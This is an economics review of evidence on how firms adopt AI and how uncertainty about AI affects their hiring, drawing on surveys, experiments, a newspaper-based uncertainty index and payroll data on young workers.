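*L'adozione dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Bellomarini, Bertolotti and colleagues, 2026), a Bank of Italy study, followed about 900 Italian firms from 2022 to 2026 and compared those that adopted AI with similar firms that had not yet done so. It found no systematic effect on sales per employee. Of the firms using AI, 70% said it had not affected their labour productivity so far, though half expected a gain within three years. The period may be too short to show the benefits, but a firm that copies an AI adopter today is mostly relying on expected gains.

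Copying can spread a mistake even when every firm reasons sensibly. Suppose AI is bad at month-end work, and each firm runs a trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time. The firms decide one after another, and each sees earlier firms' decisions but not their trial results. If the first two get misleadingly good results and invest, the third should invest even if its own trial fails, because two apparent successes outweigh one failure. Every later firm should do the same. Economists call this an information cascade. If firms follow their own trial when the evidence is evenly balanced, the whole industry ends up investing about 16% of the time. If 100 firms pooled their trial results, they would almost never make this mistake.

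The euro-area experiment may have given some firms inaccurate figures. The researchers calculated the share of firms that had invested in AI separately for 96 groups, the smallest of which had only three respondents. Ferrando and colleagues report that 89% of Belgian trading firms with at least 50 employees had invested, compared with 13% of Spanish ones. Some of that difference must be due to chance in which firms responded. Any figure that was too high pushed every firm that heard it toward investing too much.

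Competition can lead firms to waste money on AI even when their beliefs about the technology are correct. If every practice in town pays for a redesign to win the others' clients, each may be right that it would lose clients by staying out, yet all may end up with the clients they started with after spending 100 each.

Bellomarini and colleagues worry instead that firms invest too little in AI. When a firm adopts AI, some of the benefit goes to its customers, its suppliers or other firms that learn from it, and the firm ignores these gains when it decides. Software companies also have little reason to build tools for small Italian firms while few of them buy, which makes adoption less useful for everyone. Where these problems are the main obstacle, firms that copy each other bring investment closer to the right level.

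Researchers have yet to publish evidence on whether the firms in either experiment carried out their plans. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, the Italian researchers did not follow up on what firms did. For the euro-area firms, Baumann (2025), in *Innovation Across Borders*, lists a second survey or a match with company accounts as possible follow-ups, but says it is unclear whether either will be feasible.

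The Bank of Italy has since surveyed Italian firms again, and Bellomarini and colleagues report that 32% used AI in early 2026, up from 27% in 2025. Among firms that had not seen the figure, 56% had planned to use AI by 2027, so the first-year rise was less than a fifth of the planned increase. Firms are evidently slower to adopt AI than to plan for it, which is a reason to discount the 1.8-point rise in euro-area plans until someone checks the spending. The follow-up planned in *An Experiment on AI Adoption* could use the 2026 answers for a first check in Italy, by comparing firms that saw the figure with those that did not.

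## How do firms' hiring plans respond to AI?

In the summer of 2026, executives in seven countries expected AI to leave employment at their firms almost unchanged, on average, over the next three years. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives at more than 40% of the firms expected AI to change their own staff numbers, but the expected gains at some firms roughly offset the expected losses at others.

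Six months earlier, executives in four countries had expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over three years, or about 1.75 million jobs by 2028. British firms expected a cut of 1.4% and American firms 1.2%, while German and Australian firms together expected almost no change. About 37% of firms expected some effect, slightly fewer than in the summer, but more expected to lose staff (26%) than to gain them (11%).

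Some of the improvement must come from Canada, Mexico and South Africa, which joined in the summer. In the winter, Australian firms were the most hopeful, with 16% expecting gains and 16% expecting losses. If firms in the new countries were as evenly divided and supplied a third of the answers, adding them would have moved the average from −0.7% to about −0.5%, a third of the way to zero. Executives in the original countries would have had to change their minds to account for the rest. If the summer average was really −0.2%, still a small effect, the wider sample would explain nearly half of the change.

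Adding new countries to the sample could explain the whole change only if firms there expected AI to raise employment by about 1.4%, and no country's firms expected anything close to that in the winter. So many executives in the original countries probably became more hopeful. That would be a sudden reversal in Britain, where the cut in employment that firms expected had grown from 0.8% to 1.4% during 2025.

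Executives also seem to have changed their view of where the productivity gain will come from. Sales per employee rise if a firm sells more or employs fewer people, so adding the expected changes in staff and in sales per employee gives roughly the change in sales that executives expect from AI.

| Expected effect of AI over three years | Sales per employee | Employees | Implied sales |
|---|---|---|---|
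| British executives, early 2025 | +1.5% | −0.8% | +0.7% |
| British executives, winter 2025–26 | +1.9% | −1.4% | +0.5% |
| American executives, winter 2025–26 | +2.3% | −1.2% | +1.1% |
| Executives in four countries, winter 2025–26 | +1.4% | −0.7% | +0.8% |
| Executives in seven countries, summer 2026 | about +1.8% | about 0 | about +1.8% |
| American employees, December 2025 | +0.9% | +0.5% | +1.4% |

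In the winter, British executives expected about three-quarters of their productivity gain from AI to come from having fewer staff. By the summer, executives across the seven countries expected nearly all of theirs to come from selling more. A firm that expects AI to increase its sales has much less reason to stop hiring.

AI has had little effect on jobs so far. In the winter survey, more than 90% of firms reported that it had not changed their staff numbers over the past three years. The average change in staff numbers ranged from a 0.14% loss in Britain to a 0.32% gain in Australia. In *AI and Employment*, Tabarrok (2026) reports similar answers from the US Census Bureau's much larger survey. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3% of businesses said that AI had increased their employment in the past six months, 2.0% said that it had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. Two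 years earlier, 94.6% had reported no change. These percentages probably cover only firms that use AI, because the share reporting an effect in the earlier survey (5.4%) was larger than the share of all firms using AI (about 5%).

S&P Global's worldwide survey of purchasing managers had a more negative result. It found that AI had a net effect of −5 points on employment over the past year, with a forecast of −2 points for 2026. Its previous report had found a neutral to slightly positive effect.

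### Hiring less

In January 2026 the Bank of England asked some of the British firms that expected AI to shrink their workforce how they would reduce it. They expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more people leaving. This result probably rests on about 100 firms, because only a sixth of the British sample was eligible for the question and most of those firms did not expect to shrink. Similarly, *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) found, using Danish payroll records, that firms that adopted AI in 2023 fell behind their earlier growth path because they recruited less, not because they laid people off.

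The planned cuts are small enough for most firms to make without dismissing anyone. In a firm with 100 staff, a 1.4% reduction means one or two fewer people after three years. If 15 people leave each year, the firm can make the whole cut by leaving one or two of the resulting 45 vacancies unfilled.

Leaving a vacancy unfilled is also easy to reverse. If AI disappoints, the practice can advertise the job again next year, which would cost far less than replacing a dismissed bookkeeper. The waiting model predicts this pattern of fewer hires and few layoffs. But a firm that was certain AI would take over a bookkeeper's work would also rather wait for a bookkeeper to leave than pay to dismiss one. The British answers are therefore consistent with uncertainty but are not evidence of it.

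Researchers could tell the two firms apart only by their later hiring. The uncertain firm would start hiring again once it had learned enough, and the certain firm would not. The survey question cannot detect this difference because it asks about the effect on staff numbers over three years. Suppose the practice delays hiring its three juniors from 2026 to 2027 to see what AI can do. By 2029 it employs as many people as it would have anyway, so its partners can truthfully answer that AI will have no impact, even though three people will have spent a year looking for work elsewhere. A firm can therefore forecast no net change over three years while freezing hiring today.

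### Large firms and clerical jobs

American finance chiefs expected AI to cut employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, or about 502,000 jobs, based on answers that Baslandze and colleagues weighted to represent the economy. The finance chiefs responded between November 2025 and mid-January 2026, according to the Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026), before the more hopeful answers given in the summer.

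| Sector | Expected change in jobs, 2026 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-skill services | −271,000 | −444,000 to −99,000 |
| Finance | −111,000 | −148,000 to −74,000 |
| Low-skill services | −62,000 | −209,000 to +86,000 |
| Manufacturing and construction | −58,000 | −124,000 to +9,000 |
| Total | −502,000 | −741,000 to −262,000 |

About three-quarters of the expected losses are in finance and high-skill services, and the estimates for the other two sectors are indistinguishable from zero. Firms with at least 500 employees expected AI to cut their staff by 0.7% on average, while smaller firms expected a gain of 0.08%. Both groups put the effect in 2025 at almost exactly zero, so the large firms were forecasting a change they had not yet seen.

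Finance chiefs also described in their own words which roles AI would replace. Half said none, 44% named some, and 6% were unsure. These answers match the firms' numerical forecasts fairly well, since each additional occupation a firm expected AI to replace was associated with 0.43 points less forecast employment growth in 2026. Many more firms named at least one occupation that AI would enhance (536) than named at least one that it would replace (278).

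For each occupation, Baslandze and colleagues divided the number of times firms described AI as replacing it by the number of times they described AI as enhancing it. The ratio was about 2.0 for office and administrative support, 0.8 for business and financial jobs, 0.6 for computing and 0.1 for architecture and engineering. When a firm mentioned both effects for the same occupation, the researchers counted it as replacement, which raises the ratios. In the accounting practice, the bookkeeping clerks are in office and administrative support and the accountants are in business and financial jobs.

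Finance chiefs expect routine clerical workers' share of their staff to fall by more than 2 percentage points by 2028. That is a large change compared with a fall of less than 0.4% in total employment, even allowing for the longer period. They expect a larger share of skilled technical workers, such as engineers and data analysts, to offset part of the decline. But most of the clerical losses are at large firms and most of the technical gains are at small ones, so few people will move from one job to the other under the same employer. Clerks who lose their jobs are also not obvious candidates for technical jobs at other firms. The small net fall in employment is therefore a poor guide to how hard the change will be for the people it affects.

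### AI or a junior employee?

In *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (November 2026), researchers gave German managers a choice similar to the practice's choice between AI and three juniors. ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, sends a one-page questionnaire every quarter to the heads of firms with at least five employees. In the summer of 2026 it contacted 11,748 firms in manufacturing and the information economy (which includes IT companies, media agencies and tax advisers), and the final sample included 1,435 of them.

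The questionnaire asked managers to imagine that they needed extra long-term capacity for work that entry-level employees usually do. ZEW randomly assigned each firm one of two versions. In one, the tasks were standardised and clearly structured, such as maintaining data or answering recurring customer enquiries. In the other, they required judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving, as in preparing a recommendation for a particular customer. Managers then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee.

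For standardised tasks, the average answer was 3.2, just above the midpoint. For complex tasks, it was 0.54 points lower (about 0.4 standard deviations), just below the midpoint. On average, managers leaned slightly toward AI for routine work and slightly toward a person for work that needs judgement. The researchers found no clear sign that the effect of complexity differed with firm size, sector or experience with AI. Managers also wanted people to check AI's output, rating the importance of human review at 4.3 out of 5 for standardised tasks and only 0.15 points higher for complex ones.

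Both versions described entry-level work, so the result shows that managers consider what juniors do and not only their rank. The practice's first pass at reconciliations is close to the standardised version, while explaining a discrepancy to a worried client is close to the complex one. If the practice followed the German managers' tendency, it would give the first pass to AI and hire a junior to explain discrepancies to clients. But juniors usually learn to handle worried clients by spending a year or two on reconciliations, so the practice would need another way to train them.

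The managers answered a hypothetical question that gave no wages, software costs or candidates, details a real vacancy would include. Before the scenario, they answered a simpler question about how they expected AI to affect their own hiring over the next two years.

| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Less hiring | No effect | More hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level employees | 31% | 63% | 6% |
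| Experienced employees | 25% | 65% | 10% |

Firms expecting to hire fewer experienced people outnumbered those expecting to hire more by about two and a half to one. The researchers had predicted that firms would want more experienced people, who could supervise AI. Managers expected hiring to fall for everybody, but more for beginners, which would shift the mix of new hires toward experience.

These answers are much more pessimistic than the German results in the winter four-country survey, where executives expected AI to make almost no difference to their staff numbers, but the two do not necessarily conflict. The ZEW question records only the direction of the change, so a firm that expects to hire one fewer trainee counts the same as one that expects to hire fifty fewer. A firm can also hire less without shrinking if fewer people leave. Large firms are overrepresented in the sample, and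 they were the most likely to expect cuts. Among firms in the information economy with at least 100 employees, 43% expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring.

Some executives may also be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. In the German survey, 42% of firms whose revenue had fallen and was expected to keep falling expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 29% of firms whose revenue had no consistent trend. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for industry and size. Struggling firms may be more eager to save money with AI, or they may be hiring less because they have fewer customers and blaming AI because it is a more presentable explanation.

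German firms with rising revenue were more divided over how AI would affect entry-level hiring than firms with no consistent revenue trend. Fewer expected no effect (49% against 67%), while more expected an increase (11% against 5%) or a decrease (about 40% against 29%). The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the difference in the share expecting an increase is no longer statistically significant after they correct for multiple comparisons.

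### What employees expect

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed American employees in December 2025 and found that, on average, they expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years. American executives expected AI to reduce employment by 1.2%.

The employees' answers imply that AI will raise sales by about 1.4%, slightly more than the executives' 1.1%, but the two groups disagree about how many people the firm will need to make those sales. Executives decide staffing levels, which is a reason to take their answers more seriously. Their past forecasts of staff numbers also contained useful information, although the forecasts exaggerated the differences between firms.

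Employees may also be poorly placed to notice the cuts that executives have in mind. If a firm shrinks by leaving vacancies unfilled, nobody is laid off, and the remaining staff may notice only that the team is busy. The survey covered people who had jobs, so it left out anyone who had lost one to AI and anyone a firm had decided not to hire. Some employees may find it hard to imagine that their own employer will need fewer people like them.

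But employees could know something that executives do not. They reported larger productivity gains over the past three years than executives did, perhaps because they were the ones using AI. If the tools mostly help them do more for customers, they have reason to expect the firm to grow. Judging by the summer survey, executives have since moved some way toward the employees' view, though the summer average covers seven countries and the employees were all American.

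### Do less certain firms hire less?

No study has yet shown that, among firms expecting the same effect from AI, those less sure of it hire less. To test this, researchers would need to know what each firm expects, how sure it is and its later hiring. Surveys of AI and jobs record firms' expectations and hiring plans, but not how sure they are.

The gap matters most for the 63% of firms in the winter survey that expected AI to have no impact on their staff numbers. An executive who sees an 80% chance that a junior's job will survive could easily have given that answer, because no impact is by far the most likely outcome. Yet in the earlier example, the waiting model implied that a firm should hold off hiring until it was 88% sure the job would survive. Some of the firms that reported no impact may therefore already have put off hiring because of AI, while others may never have considered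 it.

The CFO Survey let finance chiefs answer "not sure" when asked how AI would change their firms' employment, but Baslandze and colleagues treat those answers as missing when they calculate the averages. The averages therefore exclude the least certain firms, which would show the effect most clearly if doubt does hold back hiring. The 6% of firms that were unsure which roles AI would replace are a separate group, and at about 40 they are too few to compare usefully with the rest.

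*Will AI Replace Juniors?* cannot separate the effect of uncertainty about AI from that of low expectations. Managers were presumably less sure that AI could handle the complex tasks, but they probably also expected it to do worse at them. The scenario also described a lasting need and asked about only two ways of meeting it, so a manager who distrusted AI had a reason to hire the junior. Real managers can also cover the work with overtime or a temporary worker while they find out what AI can do. Uncertainty about AI could therefore raise hiring where the work is urgent and lower it where the work can wait, and an average across firms might show no effect.

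In the same experiment, managers who used AI daily or several times a week scored 0.39 points higher on using AI in place of a junior, and scores were another 0.26 points higher for each additional type of AI the firm used. If experience makes managers surer about AI, the surer managers were less inclined to hire, which runs against the idea that doubt holds back hiring. However, managers were not randomly assigned to use AI frequently, and those who like AI may both use it more and rate it more highly as a replacement for staff.

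None of the other experiments isolates the effect of uncertainty about AI on hiring. Tax advisers learned how much software could do and did not change their hiring plans. Menkhoff's German firms came to expect more from AI without becoming more certain. The New Zealand firms became more certain about economic growth, rather than AI, and then employed more people.

The Survey of Business Uncertainty already collects some of the missing data. Its members give probabilities for their own future staff numbers, and in November 2025 they also answered the questions about AI. Researchers could compare firms that expected the same effect from AI and check whether those with a wider spread in their staffing forecasts went on to hire less. But a wide spread could reflect uncertainty about tariffs as easily as uncertainty about AI.

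## Has uncertainty about AI slowed hiring across the economy?

Some economists think uncertainty about AI has already slowed hiring across the United States, but nobody has yet linked a firm's doubts about AI to its own hiring. In early 2026, Yongseok Shin of Washington University in St. Louis argued in MNI's *US Labor Market 'On Pause' Amid AI Uncertainty* that employers were holding off until they saw how AI would change work, and that the pause could last "several months or even a year". According to The Independent, chief executives had told Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, that they were waiting to find out what would happen with AI, but they were also asking "What jobs can we replace?"

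If Shin is right, the waiting model predicts few hires, few layoffs and the largest slowdown in jobs where AI's effect is hardest to foresee. The American labour market fits the first two predictions. *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that employers added only 29,000 jobs in September, yet unemployment was 4.2%. Job openings, hiring and resignations barely changed in October, according to *What a "little changed" job market looks like from a recruiting perspective* (Marketplace, 2026). Goldman Sachs expects this "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

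However, the hiring slowdown is too broad for doubts about AI to explain most of it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records to show that hiring and departures have both fallen since 2022 for workers of every age, in the jobs most exposed to AI and in the least exposed. Uncertainty about what AI can do gives firms little reason to delay hiring for the least exposed jobs, such as janitors.

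Firms also hire and lay off few people when AI is already doing some of the work. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) finds that firms at first adjusted to AI coding tools by hiring fewer people, especially beginners, rather than by dismissing staff. Only the third prediction, about which jobs are affected, can help distinguish firms that are waiting from firms that are replacing workers with AI.

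### Counting uncertainty in newspapers

Juan Reyes made the first attempt to measure uncertainty about AI month by month and estimate its effect on the economy. Reyes started with about 34,000 articles that the news database Factiva files under artificial intelligence, and kept those from 20 major news outlets in the United States, Britain and the euro area. An article counts toward the AI Uncertainty Index if it contains at least one word from each of three lists. The AI list includes "machine learning" and company names such as Apple and Amazon, the economic list includes "growth" and "job", and the uncertainty list includes "risk" and "unpredictable". An article about Nvidia's growth that mentions a risk to its share price could count, even if it never mentions hiring.

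Reyes divides the number of qualifying articles in each outlet by the total it published that month, adjusts for differences in how much outlets' coverage varies, averages the results, and scales the index so that its 2016 to 2022 average is 100. The index jumped when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, and when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model in January 2025. It is almost uncorrelated with four established measures of economic, policy and stock market uncertainty.

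A month with more AI news of any kind will also have more articles that mention AI and risk together. To separate uncertainty from attention, Reyes built a second index that does not require an uncertainty word, and fitted the line

$$U_t = a + b\,N_t + e_t,$$

where $U_t$ is the uncertainty index in month $t$, $N_t$ is the index of all news about AI and the economy, and $e_t$ is what the line leaves unexplained. The amount of AI news explains 99% of the variation in the uncertainty index. Reyes treats the remaining 1% as uncertainty itself, because it is positive in months when coverage was unusually doubtful for its volume. So small a remainder could also reflect journalists' habits, such as whether they wrote "risk" or "challenge" that month.

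Reyes then put the index into a statistical model with American share prices, wages, hours, employment and industrial production from January 2016 to April 2025. The model predicts each series from recent values of all six, and Reyes used the 1% to identify the unpredicted changes that uncertainty about AI caused. In an August update in *Uncertainty*, Reyes (2026) kept only the months with a dated AI event, such as a model release or a new regulation. The table shows the estimated effects of a typical (one standard deviation) rise in uncertainty.

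| | Attention not removed | Attention removed | Attention removed, dated events only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | +0.6% | −1.1% | −0.3% |
| Hours worked | between 0 and −0.1% | nearly −0.2% | nearly −0.2% |
| Hourly wages | about 0 | −0.1%, later nearly −0.2% | −0.1% |
| Employment | small, brief rise | −0.1%, indistinguishable from 0 | close to 0 |

The estimates in the first column reflect both doubt and excitement about AI, which may be why share prices rise. Once Reyes removes the effect of attention, uncertainty appears to lower share prices, hours and wages, but only slightly. A 0.2% fall in hours is about five minutes of a 40-hour week.

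The evidence for even these effects is thin. Reyes reports 68% error bands, about a third of which would exclude zero even if the true effect were zero. The more usual 95% bands would be about twice as wide. In the February version, only one of the five economic series, hours, had a same-month link to the measure that was significant at the 5% level. The measure barely moved before ChatGPT appeared, so the estimates depend mostly on the 30 months from November 2022 to April 2025. The data end before the period Shin described.

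Reyes does not think firms are mainly postponing hires. In the August update, Reyes argues that workers who fear replacement have less power to bargain for pay, and that firms cut hours first because they have already paid to recruit and train their staff. But the model includes employment, not hiring, and employment can hold steady while hiring falls if fewer people leave. Shin thinks fear of AI is one reason so few Americans are quitting. So firms could have paused hiring even though Reyes found that employment was flat.

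The results by industry are mixed. After a rise in uncertainty, employment fell by about 0.5% in information and in professional and business services, then recovered, as it would if firms had only paused hiring. But the largest fall, 2%, was in leisure and hospitality, where AI can do little of the work. That estimate is very imprecise, and the model may be partly capturing something other than AI.

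### What journalists write and what executives believe

Journalists write about what AI might do to the whole economy, while executives plan for their own firms. Most executives surveyed in the summer of 2026 expected AI to leave their staff numbers unchanged. The changes firms did expect differed by industry, which a count of newspaper articles cannot show. The Atlanta Fed found that firms in professional and business services expected AI to reduce their hiring of workers without degrees by 1.8%, whereas manufacturers expected to need 1.0% fewer graduates.

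Firms' uncertainty may also rise at different times from the index. An accounting practice probably did not freeze hiring because DeepSeek released a model, but it might do so after its own AI trial gave confusing results in a month with little AI news. Reyes recognises that uncertainty can persist when news coverage falls. Reyes compared the index with four measures drawn from newspapers, economic forecasts and financial markets, so the comparison does not show whether the index rises when firms themselves become less certain.

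### Job advertisements

If firms pause hiring, job advertisements should fall before employment does. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (2026), by Liu and Webber of the Federal Reserve Board, compares online job advertisements with AI use from September 2023 to November 2025. It measures AI use by the share of firms in each of 72 industries that told the Census Bureau they used it, and separately by the share of each firm's advertisements that asked for AI skills.

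Neither comparison showed that AI users advertised fewer jobs. Seven of the eight industry estimates were positive, but only one was statistically significant. Among more than a million individual firms, AI adoption was associated with 0.04% to 0.13% more job advertisements in 2025, which Liu and Webber treat as zero. They note that the result is not evidence of cause and effect, and that gains in some occupations may hide losses in others.

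This is good evidence that AI users have not sharply cut their recruitment overall, but it hardly tests Shin's claim, because a firm that is waiting to see what AI can do may not have adopted it. If the waiting firms had cut recruitment most, the adopters would look better by comparison and the estimates would be slightly positive, as most of them are. Liu and Webber also remove whatever affected all firms in the same month, so a pause that every firm joined would not show up in their estimates.

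Studies that compare occupations come closer to the third prediction, but two regional Federal Reserve banks disagree about the results. Both used the same database of job advertisements and Anthropic's measure of how much of each job people already automate with its AI. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) found that advertisements for exposed occupations had been falling behind since before 2022, and that the gap stopped growing after 2023. Advertisements for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations moved roughly in parallel.

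In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, Dodini and Smith compare occupations within the same industry in Texas. An occupation whose share of automatable tasks was 10 percentage points higher than another's had 5% fewer job advertisements by the end of 2023, relative to the other, and about 8% fewer by early 2025. They estimate that AI reduced all online job advertisements in Texas by 2.6% in 2025, and they find similar patterns between occupations nationwide.

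The methods differ in ways that could matter. The New York researchers divided occupations into two groups, while Dodini and Smith used a sliding scale and compared jobs only within the same industry, which keeps a slump in technology firms from looking like an effect of AI. But if the New York researchers dated the decline correctly, generative AI cannot have started it, either by doing the work or by making employers nervous.

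### Young workers on the payroll

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have the clearest evidence of unusual changes in employment in jobs exposed to AI. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month in the records of ADP, an American payroll company. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed jobs had 89 at the end and the others had 110, a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

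The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Layoffs would have raised departures in those jobs relative to others, but departures fell at least as much there. Either waiting or replacement could explain the drop in hiring, but the type of AI use points toward replacement. Young workers lost ground in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in such use, but not in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

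Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, but they tested several objections to that explanation. The difference between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations stayed at 18 points after they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and shrank only slightly when they excluded technology firms. It halved to 9 points when they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. That could mean that graduates are struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or that AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. In the second case, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

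The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the payroll sample but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is within the survey's margin of error. Large firms and exposed occupations make up a larger share of the payroll sample than of the economy as a whole. According to SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a Stanford review, unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 points among the most exposed workers and 0.85 points among the least exposed.

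The SIEPR review also questions the timing of the decline, because AI models could do little in 2022. In an earlier version of the payroll study, after Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls, the decline was not notable until 2024, when AI was more capable and more firms used it. The later date makes it more plausible that AI had an effect, but it doesn't show whether the firms were using AI or waiting for it.

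### Other reasons for weak hiring

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make hiring harder to justify, and a Brookings Institution research review cites two studies that date the decline in jobs exposed to AI to before ChatGPT. But the gap among young workers has kept widening since rates stabilised and then fell. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a measure of interest-rate sensitivity that comes from pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss what happened to office work in 2022. Rates could soon matter again, since Marketplace's *Is the low-hire, low-fire labor market showing signs of change?* (2026) describes worries that raising them to fight inflation would hurt employment.

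Firms have also been uncertain about much besides AI. In April 2026 the Beige Book, the Federal Reserve's roundup of reports from businesses, described many firms as waiting to see how the war in the Middle East would turn out before hiring or investing, according to Allwork.Space's *U.S. Fed Report Flags Growing Hiring Hesitation* (2026). The option value of waiting would cause the same delay whether firms were unsure about oil or AI. HR Brew (2025) reports that in a survey of employers' plans for early 2026, 22% of the companies planning no change in staff were waiting to see what happened. Its explanations for the pause in hiring include tariffs and weak consumer spending.

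The survey's industry results fit poorly with Shin's claim. Information and finance, where AI could change a great deal of the work, had the strongest hiring plans after construction and real estate. In each, the share of employers planning to add staff exceeded the share planning cuts by more than 30 percentage points. If doubts about AI were the main thing slowing hiring, these industries should have had some of the weakest plans. However, employers may not carry out their plans, and an industry can grow while leaving its junior posts empty.

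Over-hiring during the pandemic is another possible explanation. In *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), Irwin and Brown describe an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. The researchers who made the estimate acknowledge that interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom may account for part of the shortfall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that, relative to the occupations least exposed to AI, young people's employment in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The end of the boom could explain the first 13 points of that fall, which returned the gap to its pre-pandemic level, but not the 17 that followed.

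Finally, some firms may blame AI for decisions they would have made anyway. The Brookings review points out that a chief executive can take more pride in a hiring freeze attributed to AI than in one attributed to past over-hiring. The responses of German managers in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* give some reason to suspect this. Firms with falling revenue were more likely than others to expect AI to reduce their hiring of beginners, but the difference was larger for experienced staff (41% against 23%). AI does more of a beginner's work than an expert's, so the larger difference for experienced staff suggests that some of these firms would hire less anyway because they are short of money.

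Executives who say they are waiting have a similar incentive. Shin says that no chief executive wants to be the first to call AI overblown and start hiring again. If so, the conversations Waller described are weak evidence about why firms are not hiring.

### Telling a pause from a replacement

An employer waiting to see what AI can do and one whose AI already does the work both leave the vacancy unfilled, but they should differ in other ways.

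| | Firms are waiting | AI already does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that hire less | Those least sure about AI, whether or not they use it | Those that use AI most heavily |
| Jobs most affected | Those AI might do but mostly does not yet | Those people already use AI to automate |
| How the work gets done meanwhile | Overtime and temporary staff | AI, with little extra help |
| Hiring if AI then disappoints | Recovers | Was never waiting on the answer |

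The evidence on jobs leans toward replacement, because young workers have fared worst in jobs where people already use AI to automate tasks. But no study has compared these jobs with those whose future is most uncertain. *Rethinking Investments in Human Capital in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Palazzo, 2026) offers a measure that would make this possible. It defines uncertainty about an occupation as half the gap between the share of tasks AI could do in theory and the share it does now. If AI could do 80% of a job's tasks but does 20%, the uncertainty is 30 points. By this measure, architecture and engineering are among the most uncertain fields, and skilled manual trades are among the least. If hiring has fallen most in the fields with the widest gaps, that would support Shin.

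A test of this kind would also have to account for workers' own uncertainty. Palazzo uses the measure to model how students choose careers, and finds that risk-averse students avoid uncertain fields, reducing employment in the most uncertain one by up to 7%. Employers would then hire fewer young architects because fewer had trained. Pay could help distinguish a shortage of applicants from a shortage of vacancies, since only the first should raise it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear link between AI exposure and young recruits' starting pay.

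Reyes found that hours fell when uncertainty about AI rose. This is evidence against a hiring pause, because a firm that needs work done but has put off hiring should ask its existing staff to work more overtime. Reyes's result is the reverse of what Choi and colleagues found after ordinary rises in uncertainty, when firms employed fewer people but kept hours steady. Reyes's estimates are too imprecise to settle the question, but they are the only ones that concern AI.

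Data on which firms have cut back would be the most direct evidence. In a New York Fed survey from August 2025, only 1% of service firms that used AI had laid anyone off because of it in the previous six months, according to Liberty Street Economics (2025). About 12% had scaled back hiring because of it, and a similar share had added people with AI skills, according to PYMNTS's *NY Fed Sees Little Job Fallout From AI*. The survey asked only firms that used AI about these changes, so it missed firms that were holding back on both AI and hiring. Federal statistics cannot fill this gap yet. Beech (2026) explains in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* that government surveys often ask firms only whether they use AI and do not connect the answers to what happens to their workers.
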